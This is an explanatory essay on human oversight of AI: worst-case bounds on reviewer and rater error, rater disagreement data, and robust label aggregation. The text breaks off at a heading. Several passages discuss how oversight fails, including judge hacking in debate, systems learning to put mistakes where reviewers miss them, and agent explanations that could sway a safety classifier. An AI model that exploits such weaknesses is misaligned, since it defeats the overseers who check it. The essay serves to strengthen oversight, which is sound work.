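# Designing human oversight of AI that holds up when the weakest overseer fails

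## What overseers do and what a worst-case guarantee says

Human oversight of AI means having people check what an AI system writes or does, either to train the system or to decide whether an action may go ahead. An overseer is anyone whose verdict serves either purpose. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government research body), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) find that developers depend on human judgement at every stage: curating training data, learning from people's preferences, auditing finished systems and monitoring them in use. They also think researchers have examined those judgements remarkably little, and they list limited attention and limited expertise among the bottlenecks.

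Most oversight schemes make a generous assumption about the overseer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), another AISI paper, points out that schemes that break a hard question into easier pieces for people to check assume a single human can judge each piece clearly and correctly. A worst-case guarantee does not rely on that assumption. It is a limit on error or harm that holds for every overseer the stated assumptions allow, however badly that person performs. How useful this limit is depends on what the assumptions allow, and "the weakest overseer" can mean at least four different things.

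### Raters, judges and reviewers

A rater scores or compares AI answers to produce training data. Developers use this data mainly for preference training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps. First, raters rank several outputs of a language model by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, if more than one person ranked the same outputs, the developer merges the rankings, for instance by majority. Third, the developer uses the result to build a reward model, a second model that can score any output, including ones no person has seen. Fourth, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce more outputs that the reward model scores highly. A rater's mistake can therefore affect much more than the answer the rater misjudged. Some newer methods skip the reward model and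 train directly on the comparisons, but they depend on the same raters.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, often a person, reads the transcript and decides which side is right. The hope is that judges can follow arguments they could never have come up with, and that lying will be hard when an equally able opponent is looking for flaws. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge accepts or rejects it without an opponent's help.

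Irving and Askell, both then at OpenAI, described the problem with this early on in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They expected people to differ in how well they judge debates, and thought debate would add reasoning power to a strong judge but magnify the biases of a weak one. If that is right, debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it. Irving and Askell called the threshold "only intuition" and warned that it might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall short on many of them. They hoped researchers could find or train "superjudges", like the amateur forecasters who outpredict professionals year after year. That would raise the standard of the people selected, but it would leave open what happens when the selection goes wrong.

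A reviewer approves or blocks an action or output of an AI agent, a model that can run commands, edit files or use other tools. Reviewers usually do this through a permission prompt, where the software pauses, shows the proposed action and waits for a yes or no. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, originally required approval before running commands or modifying files. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated classifier the default reviewer on several of its plans. It still recommends, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

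### What counts as a mistake

The miss rate is the share of bad items that an overseer lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of good items that it rejects. Lowering one tends to raise the other, as Anthropic's published results for its classifier show. A fast first stage, instructed to err on the side of blocking, had a miss rate of 6.6% on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and a false alarm rate of 8.5% on 10,000 ordinary ones. Adding a slower second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first one flags, cut the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

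A guarantee that limits only misses is therefore easy to meet, because a reviewer who blocks everything misses nothing. Such a reviewer is useless, since the agent gets no work done and its users have good reason to switch the reviewer off. A useful guarantee limits both the miss rate and the rate of wrongful blocks, though the two failures need not count equally. Irving and Askell argue that inaction is usually a safe fallback, with exceptions such as a driver whose brakes have failed and who must swerve one way or the other. Where they are right, blocking too much mostly wastes time and money.

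Raters who compare two answers and judges who must name a winner cannot reject everything. For them, the two rates become a single rate, the share of cases in which they choose the worse answer.

All of these rates assume that an item is good or bad regardless of what the overseer thinks of it, which is not always true. Coyne distinguishes three roles a rater might play: extending the designers' judgement to new cases, providing evidence about some fact, or exercising authority as a representative of the public. A rater in the third role who disagrees with the majority has not made an error. Raters often disagree, and disagreement alone does not show who is wrong, or whether anyone is. Guarantees about the weakest overseer therefore apply only where a right answer exists, even if nobody can see it at the time. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* restricts its research agenda in the same way.

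The important distinction among real errors is between random and systematic ones. Random errors vary between people or occasions, so averaging many verdicts reduces them. Systematic errors are shared or repeated, so averaging does not remove them. Psychologists have documented many systematic errors. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues mention anchoring (a number seen earlier drags later estimates towards it), context effects (an irrelevant third option changes which of two others people prefer) and satisficing (people stop looking once they find something good enough). They argue that these distortions contaminate the feedback used to train commercial AI systems. Expertise does not reliably prevent systematic errors. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a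 medium for light waves, without evidence for it. Polling more of them would not have helped. Irving and Askell use Condorcet's jury theorem to make a similar point about votes, that a majority vote can turn weakly good judgement into strong judgement but can also make weakly bad judgement worse.

### Ten reviewers

Suppose a company employs ten reviewers. Nine of them each catch 95% of the bad items they review, and the tenth catches 20%. The average catch rate is (9 × 95 + 20) / 10 = 87.5%, so if the company assigns items at random, 12.5% of the bad ones get through. With the same staff, 80% get through if every bad item happens to go to the tenth reviewer.

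In general, if reviewer i receives a share wᵢ of the bad items and has a miss rate of mᵢ, the share of bad items that gets through is the sum of wᵢ × mᵢ over all reviewers. Random assignment among the ten reviewers makes every wᵢ equal to one tenth. Uneven weights move the result towards the miss rates of the reviewers who receive more of the bad items. For example, if half the bad items go to the tenth reviewer and the rest to the other nine, 42.5% get through.

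The weights can shift without any ill will. The weak reviewer may work the night shift, when fewer people can notice an agent misbehaving. Or the agent may try again after a refusal. If a reviewer is picked at random for each attempt and the miss rates stay the same, a bad action has a 12.5% chance of approval on the first try and a 49% chance within five tries.

The example also shows why the average is a poor guide to where to direct effort. Training the nine good reviewers until they catch 99% raises the average catch rate to 91.1% but leaves the worst case unchanged. Improving the tenth reviewer from 20% to 60% raises the average by about as much, to 91.5%, and also cuts the share that can get through in the worst case from 80% to 40%.

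The worst case, the largest mᵢ, matters if an adversary picks the weights. Otherwise, 12.5% is the right forecast. In an October 2025 talk, published as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, AISI's chief scientist Geoffrey Irving raised the related question of whether making AI systems do what people want is a security problem, with an adversary on the other side, or a navigation problem, a search for regions of training that produce good behaviour. He thought nobody knows which it is.

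### Four meanings of "weakest"

The ten-reviewer example uses the simplest meaning of "worst case," the worst individual in a known pool. To guarantee anything on that basis, the company needs a closed list of reviewers and a measured miss rate for each, and it has to assume that those rates will hold for future work. It can then promise that the overall miss rate won't exceed the worst reviewer's, however the work is assigned, even through bad luck or malice. A bound of 80% is dismal, but the company can improve it by retraining one person or letting that person go.

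Often nobody knows who the weak reviewers are, so a second approach assumes only that at most a fraction α of reviewers may answer arbitrarily and that the rest meet a stated standard. Arbitrary reviewers may click at random, approve everything or even collude. The guarantee applies to the rule that assigns items or combines verdicts, and it holds even if nobody identifies these reviewers. Suppose α is 10% and everyone else misses 5% of bad items. If one reviewer is picked at random for each item, at most α + (1 − α) × 5% = 14.5% of bad items get through. This is slightly worse than the 12.5% above because the arbitrary tenth may now approve everything. If all ten reviewers vote, one of them arbitrary, and five objections are enough to block an item, a bad item gets through only when at least five of the nine good reviewers miss it. If their mistakes are independent, that happens about 3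 times in 100,000. Once arbitrary voters can make up half the panel, a majority vote gives no guarantee.

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose the nine good reviewers all miss the same 5% of bad items because those items exploit something none of them knows. The ten-person vote now lets through 5% of bad items, about 1,500 times as many as before, and hiring ten more people with the same training would not lower that rate. The weak point here is a fraction ε of questions that everyone gets wrong. A guarantee of this kind needs an upper bound on ε over a stated range of questions, plus the assumption that people answer all other questions in that range correctly. It can then limit how many verdicts are wrong, regardless of who gives them.

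That limit depends on the mix of questions, which an AI system may change during training. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval concentrates a system's remaining mistakes among those its reviewers are least likely to catch. A system that has shifted toward the bad 5% of questions could produce most of its bad output there, and a small ε would then offer little reassurance. Some recent debate protocols aim to stay reliable despite a small ε, which is a much stronger property than a low error rate on an ordinary test.

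The fourth meaning concerns time, since even a good overseer performs worse at some hours than at others. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions in which one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session, and about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more other prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so the figures compare different people rather than tracking the same person over time. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts. Still, a decline is plausible, and an average over the whole session would hide it. A guarantee about the worst hour requires a measured limit on how far performance falls under a given workload, and a rule that keeps the workload within the range tested. The guarantee then covers any moment of the working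 day, including one an attacker chooses. Shorter sessions and rotation can improve it, but neither helps with a question that every overseer gets wrong.

### Inattention, incompetence and manipulation

A miss rate of 80% does not reveal why the tenth reviewer misses so much, and the remedy depends on the reason.

Inattention means that the person could have judged the item but did not really look. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of what agents do to people's files, found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports. It attributes 80 reports to users who had turned on automatic approval because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. UK AISI notes that a person auditing an AI system may see a stream of material that is nearly all fine, which makes it hard to stay alert for the exception. Fewer prompts help, and so do seeded tests, in which items with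 known answers are slipped into the normal work to measure the miss rate.

An incompetent overseer examines a request but cannot judge whether to approve it. The same study of agents and files counts 31 reports in which the prompt gave the user too little information. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, which the prompt does not show. Judges of debates can fail in the same way. In an informal trial that Irving and Askell describe, a layperson judging a debate on theoretical computer science misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater did not notice the misunderstanding, so it went uncorrected. In their next trial they let the judge ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest side. Two informal debates prove little, but asking questions gave judges the kind of information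 the first judge had lacked.

Help from another AI system, the obvious remedy for incompetence, can make oversight worse. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports judgements from 416 raters, some working alone and some with AI assistance. On questions that the AI model got wrong, three-person committees working alone were right 36.7% of the time, while committees whose members saw three candidate answers from the model were right 20.6% of the time. Committees with the same kind of help also missed more unsafe plans for AI agents (18.8%, compared with 10.3% for committees working alone). The records do not establish that raters were assigned to the two conditions at random, so some of the gap may come from differences between the groups. Overall accuracy was nearly the same (62.5% alone, 61.7% with help), so someone watching only that figure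 would have missed these differences. People who defer to the assistant adopt its mistakes, so errors that would otherwise have varied from person to person become shared.

In manipulation, the fault lies partly in the item under review. The overseer pays attention and knows the subject, but approves a bad answer or action because of the form it takes. When the overseer judges a debate, winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right is usually called judge hacking. It requires no intent to deceive. Irving and Askell observe that a system trained on human verdicts might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best. Giving the overseer more time may not help, because a careful reader takes in more of a misleading argument than a careless reader does. Sensible defences restrict what the overseer sees or, as in debate, add someone with a motive to object. Anthropic,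 for example, shows its classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions but withholds the agent's explanations, so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision.

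## How much human raters differ in preference training

Preference training begins with a person choosing between two AI answers. Two people shown the same pair disagree about a quarter of the time, and more often in some projects. They disagree partly because their tastes or values differ and partly because they make mistakes. A guarantee about the weakest rater also requires knowing how far individual raters fall below the average, which few published datasets show.

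### From recruitment to dataset

Two projects from 2022 selected their raters differently. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to provide ratings for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences. OpenAI chose them partly for how well they handled sensitive prompts and partly for how often they agreed with the researchers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) reports that Anthropic instead judged crowd workers by their writing, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. Anthropic banned a few people for very poor data but did not filter anyone by agreement or another direct measure of label quality.

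The instructions differed too. OpenAI gave its contractors detailed written guidance and a chat room for questions, while Anthropic largely let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Detailed instructions leave less room for personal interpretation, but they can push all raters in the same wrong direction. For example, Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged too much partly because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain claims.

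Agreement between raters also depends on how many questions they are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave a single overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Some raters probably put helpfulness first when answering the single question, while others put safety first.

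Anthropic's workers chatted with a model and picked one of two replies at each turn. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers at once, which is faster because ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. But one careless ranking can put dozens of related errors into the data.

The last step discards information. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so a bad label usually entered the dataset with no second label to check it against. Anthropic let workers indicate how strongly they preferred an answer, but dropped the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally.

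### How often raters agree

Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) found that raters agreed 72% of the time. InstructGPT's raters agreed 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening does not necessarily produce more agreement. Anthropic's figure was lower, about 63%, but it measures agreement between crowd workers and the company's own researchers on some 320 examples, which Bai and colleagues suspected were unrepresentative.

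In a simple model of rater agreement, every pair has a better answer and each rater picks it with probability a, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 72.6% then corresponds to raters who are right about 84% of the time.

Measured disagreement between raters depends heavily on how ties are treated. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared AI-generated research ideas and could call a comparison a tie. Two raters gave the same verdict only 44% of the time, but they picked opposite winners only 10% of the time. In the remaining cases, one picked a winner and the other called a tie. If raters must pick a winner, two who see no difference will disagree about half the time. This disagreement does little harm, since neither answer is much worse than the other.

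### Asking the same person twice

Differences in taste could in principle explain all disagreement between people, but they don't as easily explain why a person contradicts their own earlier choice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

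The formula above gives 68% if each person picks their own usual favourite 80% of the time. Two people with identical tastes and the same instability would also agree with each other only 68% of the time. Agreement of around 70% between raters therefore does not prove that they value different things.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot answers. In PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful a request is, from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of these pairs, and the median PluriHarms rater on 36.7%. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is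 routine and does not come from a few unreliable people.

The 56.4% figure from PRISM probably overstates the problem. The software matched prompts but not answers, and a rater who gives 90 to a good answer and 40 to a poor answer to the same question is rating correctly. In a narrower set of 683 pairs, 136 (19.9%) were inconsistent, and only 65 of those involved identical answers. The 56.4% seems to come from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, where differences between answers may account for many of the gaps.

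Some PRISM cases rule out that explanation. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 in which a person's scores for identical answers from the same model differed by at least 15 points. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", meaning that the rater had no real preference and gave a number because the task required one. They attributed another 14 to preferences that people construct on the spot, such as whether a neutral answer about a celebrity is balanced or evasive. Because they selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, the cases do not show how common such reversals are.

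PluriHarms gives a better idea of that because people rate the request itself, so the ratings can't be affected by differences between AI answers. Four of its seven prompt pairs differ in ways that should affect the score. The researchers judged the other three equivalent, and 16.7% of the paired ratings on those three differed by more than 30 points.

The equivalent pairs also show the difference between random and systematic error. Two requests about reverse-engineering an app had average scores of 48.2 and 49.3, although 22.2% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. Those differences went in both directions and cancelled out. Two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems averaged 79.6 and 64.7. One researcher judged these two requests equivalent. If that is right, the wording shifted the scores of the group as a whole, and a larger group's scores would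 have shifted too.

PluriHarms also offers the stronger evidence against blaming a few bad raters. Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much each person's scores varied within a topic, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they varied across random sets of their ratings. Most people were more consistent within topics than chance would predict. Consistency varied continuously from person to person, with no separate cluster of bad raters. Age, education, politics and personality measures explained almost none of this variation, so a developer could not have found the least consistent raters by screening for those traits.

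### Strain and working conditions

Raters' preferences might also shift together. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that sustained stress or distressing material could change which answers raters prefer, for instance by drawing them towards those that offer immediate comfort. If a fraction f of ratings come from people under such strain, and the strain raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ, that answer's overall share rises by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, a pair that would have split 50–50 splits 53–47. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would not remove this shift.

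Shared conditions can also reduce how much information a large workforce provides. If raters work in groups of n and answers within each group have a correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent raters is the total number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters provide as much information as about 48 independent ones.

All of these numbers are illustrative. Evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that nobody has directly measured the correlation among preference raters. They make five predictions but have not tested them. The most direct is that raters favour comforting answers more as they see more distressing content, and testing it would require records that only AI developers and their contractors hold. Their proposed pilot would check whether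 certain measures of emotional style work on three versions of an open model. Even a positive result would not show that strained raters had caused the style.

### Different values or mistakes

Coyne's three roles imply that a minority view is not always a mistake. Asking the same people again helps distinguish settled views from mistakes, because someone with a settled view should give the same answer.

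*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) measures both how consistent raters are with themselves and how much they agree with each other, though its raters scored how similar two answers were, not which they preferred. When raters saw a pair again in reversed order, every new score fell within one point of the old one on a five-point scale. Yet agreement between raters was 0.61 for similarity of form and only 0.33 for similarity of meaning, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Careless raters would not have repeated their scores so closely, so these raters probably had steady but different ideas of what it means for two answers to mean the same thing.

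Raters can disagree consistently without holding different values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will give the same ratings when tested again, so the remedy is to ask a clearer question.

Discussion can also help show whether raters disagree because one of them overlooked something. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. This suggests that much of their disagreement came from oversights, although some researchers may simply have given in. Discussion might well not resolve a disagreement about whether a political joke is harmful.

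Removing inconsistent raters can change the values a dataset reflects as well as reduce its noise. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five, drawing only from the more consistent half instead of from all raters changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts. A developer who kept only the more consistent raters would get cleaner data but also a stricter model, perhaps unintentionally. Weighting raters by their estimated reliability carries the same risk.

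### Why agreement is not accuracy

The formula for agreement gives the same result if a and 1 − a are swapped, so raters who are right 16% of the time agree as often (73% of the time) as raters who are right 84% of the time. Raters can be that bad on particular kinds of question, though nobody expects it in general. Bai and colleagues told their crowd workers that lying isn't helpful, but the workers still often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. Clicking a link would have exposed the fabrication. If two raters both skip that step and agree, their agreement makes the data look more reliable, and agreement from a third who also skips it adds to that impression.

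Raters who pass their work to a chatbot create the same problem on a larger scale. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers who collect written answers from crowd workers. Of the 100 with experience of such studies, 44 had noticed chatbot use, as had 60% of those with more than five years' experience. They cite earlier estimates that about a third of workers use chatbots for writing tasks.

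Researchers who noticed workers using chatbots mostly relied on a telltale writing style or suspiciously fast work. A click on "answer A" has no writing style to check, and Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* that the usual detectors need text and do not suit multiple-choice labels. The share of preference ratings that come from chatbots is therefore hard to estimate, and the figures for written answers may be a poor guide to it.

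Checking how often workers agree could encourage them to use chatbots. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two AI judges gave the same verdict 82% of the time, almost twice the rate for two people. Workers who all consulted chatbots would probably agree more often than honest workers do, so a company that rewarded agreement would favor them.

### Experts and crowd workers

Experts provide an outside check on crowd labels, though an imperfect one. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), six crowd workers labelled German TikTok material for hate speech, and an expert then labelled 120 of the items without seeing their answers. The expert matched the crowd's majority label on 88.3% of items, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual workers more than the workers agreed with each other (0.65 against 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect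 agreement). We would expect this if much of the workers' error is random, and it supports using majority voting on this task.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers text classification rather than preference training. It reports that 165 crowd workers, classifying texts from published studies, agreed less with the original human coders than language models did. The gap appeared both on tasks the coders found easy and on harder ones.

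Experts also disagree when the criterion is vague. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated AI replies to people seeking emotional support, using the same kind of scale for each criterion. Their agreement was 0.80 on how much a reply soothed the person but 0.40 on how much it endorsed the person's view, and the margin of error for the lower figure extended almost to chance level. Replacing crowd workers with experts would not settle such questions.

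### What averages hide about the worst raters

Average ratings can be consistent even when individual raters are unreliable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertising in AI answers, reports a split-half reliability of about 0.97, meaning that two random halves of the data gave nearly identical overall results. But any careless raters will be spread across both halves, and a bias that all raters share will appear in both.

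Average agreement also reveals little about how much raters differ. If ten raters are each right 84% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree with one another 73.1% of the time. Average agreement is still 73.1% if nine of them are right 88% of the time and the tenth flips a coin. When each comparison gets only one rater, every comparison assigned to the coin-flipping rater gets a worthless label.

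The damage a poor rater can do also depends on how much that person rates. About 20 workers produced some 80% of Anthropic's data, an average of 4% each, so one poor rater among them could have affected thousands of comparisons. Readers would need the number of ratings per worker, not just the number of workers, to see this risk.

Published figures often leave out the worst raters because they describe only the data that remains after quality checks. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgements (15.5%) for failed attention checks, missing answers and other odd behaviour. The hate-speech study recruited eight crowd workers and kept six. These exclusions are sensible, but the resulting figures provide little evidence about how an unfiltered workforce would perform, or about people who pass the checks and later stop paying attention.

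Ghafouri and colleagues could plot the consistency of individual raters only because their two datasets identify who rated what and include similar or repeated items. They note that more widely used preference datasets lack such repeats. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a project of 10,000 ratings would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. Each of five raters would then see about 100 items twice, enough to pick out anyone whose choices are close to random. Repeats would not catch a rater who makes the same mistake both times, so the developer also needs seeded tests.

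## Combining ratings when some raters are careless or wrong

A developer who can't identify every poor rater can still limit the damage by collecting enough labels and combining them well. How much this helps depends on the kind of mistakes the raters make.

### Random flips

Let P be the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B when nothing goes wrong. Suppose raters then record the opposite choice in a fraction ρ of cases, whatever the pair. (In the previous section ρ stood for a correlation; here it is a flip rate.) The data show a win for A if a rater preferred A and recorded it correctly, or preferred B and recorded it wrongly:

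(1 − ρ)P + ρ(1 − P) = (1 − 2ρ)P + ρ

If 20% of ratings are flipped, an 80% preference looks like 68%, and a 50% preference still looks like 50%. The better answer stays ahead as long as the flip rate ρ is below one half. At one half, every pair looks like a tie, and above it, the worse answer leads.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses this formula to correct direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. At a flip rate (ρ) of 20%, the corrected training objective counts each label 1.33 times as recorded and subtracts 0.33 times its reverse, so that the flips cancel on average. Training still needs more data when labels are flipped. The paper's bound on the error is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ρ) and falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, so keeping it constant takes 1/(1 − 2ρ)²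 times as many comparisons. That is 2.8 times as many at 20% flips and 25 times as many at 40%. The proof assumes that the developer knows ρ. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues choose it by cross-validation, which tests different values on data held back from training.

Reversed labels can considerably damage a reward model before the damage shows in its accuracy, the usual measure. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF, the comparisons that Anthropic collected from crowd workers, after reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of the labels were reversed for a small model, and when 33% were reversed for a larger one.

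The formula predicts this pattern. A reward model converts a preference P into a score gap of ln(P/(1 − P)), so a 95% preference becomes a gap of 2.94. When 16% of the labels are flipped, the same preference looks like 81% and the gap shrinks to 1.42. The answers are still in the right order, and accuracy measures only the order. With half the labels flipped, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 64 candidate answers worked no better than choosing at random.

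Estimates of how common bad labels are depend on the definition. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the pairs in HH-RLHF are noisy. If those were all random flips, only 22% of the original signal would remain. But many are probably pairs in which neither answer is much better, which had little signal to lose. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), researchers replaced labels with random ones instead of reversing them. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 84.3% to 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced and to 75.7% with half replaced. Random labels are often right by chance, so these levels correspond to flip rates of very roughly 12% and 25%.

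Asking raters to confirm their own choices may not catch many flipped ratings. Wu had 50 people compare AI answers and then justify each choice. On 200 occasions, the justification page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed 9% of these swaps. Showing the two answers side by side would have made the swaps easier to spot. The page did not do this, but real rating tools may not either.

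### Errors that lean one way

The flip rate probably varies between pairs, although assuming a constant rate is convenient. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the chance of a flip depend on the content of the pair. This matters because the overall rate can be low while the rate for one kind of pair is above one half. Suppose 5% of comparisons include an answer with a fabricated source, and raters pick that answer 80% of the time. These mistakes add only 4 percentage points to the overall flip rate, but the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers with fabricated sources.

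Wu also tested reversing labels on certain pairs. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps changed the reward model's preference on 40% of comparisons, nearly as many as reversing half of all labels at random (44%). Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps changed 23%. Errors on close calls therefore seem to matter a great deal, but the test was harsher than ordinary carelessness because it reversed every targeted label, whereas someone guessing on a close call would be right about half the time.

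Systematic errors can also change which answer wins, even when no single rater is far off. In the example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, strain on some raters raises a comforting answer's share by 3 percentage points, which adds 0.12 to its score advantage on an evenly matched pair. If the accurate answer should have led by 51 to 49, it now trails by 48 to 52. Random flips at a rate below one half could not cause this reversal. The model in training can then learn to exploit the error.

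Some systematic errors are nearly harmless, because raters who are all too generous to the same degree can still rank answers correctly. When *Beyond Binary Preferences* shifted ratings consistently along the scale, accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%. The damaging errors are those that favour one kind of answer over another.

### When a majority vote works

The simplest way to combine labels is to take a vote. If three raters are each independently right with probability p, the majority is right when all three are right (p³) or exactly two are (3p²(1 − p)), which gives a total probability of 3p² − 2p³. Under the simple model in the previous section, InstructGPT's agreement rate implies that raters are right 84% of the time. The majority of three such raters is right 93% of the time. If each rater is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time, and if each is right 40%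 of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

One bad rater can undo the benefit of a three-person majority vote. If one member of the panel always picks the worse answer, both of the others must be right, which happens with probability p². For raters who are right 84% of the time, that is 71%, so the panel does worse than one honest rater. If a tenth of a large workforce always picks the worse answer and the developer draws panels at random, each vote is right 75.6% of the time and a panel of three is right 85% of the time, about as often as one honest rater.

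In a large panel, luck evens out and the proportions decide the result. Suppose a fraction α of raters answers arbitrarily and the rest are independently right with probability p. In the worst case, all the arbitrary raters vote for the wrong answer. The correct votes then come only from honest raters and make up a share (1 − α)p of the total. The right answer wins if this share exceeds one half, which requires

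α < 1 − 1/(2p)

The limit is about 29% for p = 0.7, 40% for p = 0.84 and 44% for p = 0.9. It reaches 50% only if honest raters never make mistakes. Enlarging the panel makes it more likely to be right below the limit and more likely to be wrong above it.

Careless raters are much less dangerous than this worst case. Someone who clicks at random is right half the time, so the share of correct votes is (1 − α)p + α/2. If p is above one half, so is this share, unless everyone clicks at random. But the margin over one half shrinks. When half the raters click at random, the margin halves, and the panel must be about four times as large to be equally reliable. The limit on α matters when raters are wrong on the same items, either because they collude or because they have all passed their work to the same chatbot.

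If errors are purely random, voting may not be the best use of money. At 84% accuracy, Chowdhury and colleagues' bound implies that single labels require about 2.2 times as many comparisons as perfect labels would. Labelling every comparison three times cuts this to about 1.3 times as many comparisons, but requires 4.0 times as many labels in total. OpenAI's choice to buy only one label for most comparisons therefore makes sense if new comparisons are cheap and the errors are random, but it leaves the developer with little data for identifying bad raters.

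### How many raters a crowd is worth

The calculations above assume that honest raters make independent mistakes. By the formula in the previous section, n raters whose errors have a correlation of r count as only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Twenty raters with a correlation of 0.2 count as 20/4.8, or about four. At that correlation no crowd, however large, counts as more than 1/r = 5.

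*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how many independent labels a set of human labels is worth, using three datasets in which 100 people had labelled each item, mostly by stating whether one sentence follows from another. Ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies correlations of about 0.16 to 0.08. These figures probably overstate how independent people are, because Kohli took the majority of the 100 labels as the right answer and so did not count mistakes that most people shared.

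Nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges. On one dataset, their majority vote was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

The effective number of judges measures how precise an average is, which is different from how often a vote is right. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that three leading AI models from different companies counted as only 1.4 independent judges, yet their majority was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed panel of eleven that included weaker models counted as 3.8 judges but was right less often, 91.5% of the time. An average correlation can also hide a small group of raters with a shared blind spot. When Hossain and colleagues concentrated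 errors within such a group, the measured correlation could fall while the vote became less reliable.

### Medians and trimmed means

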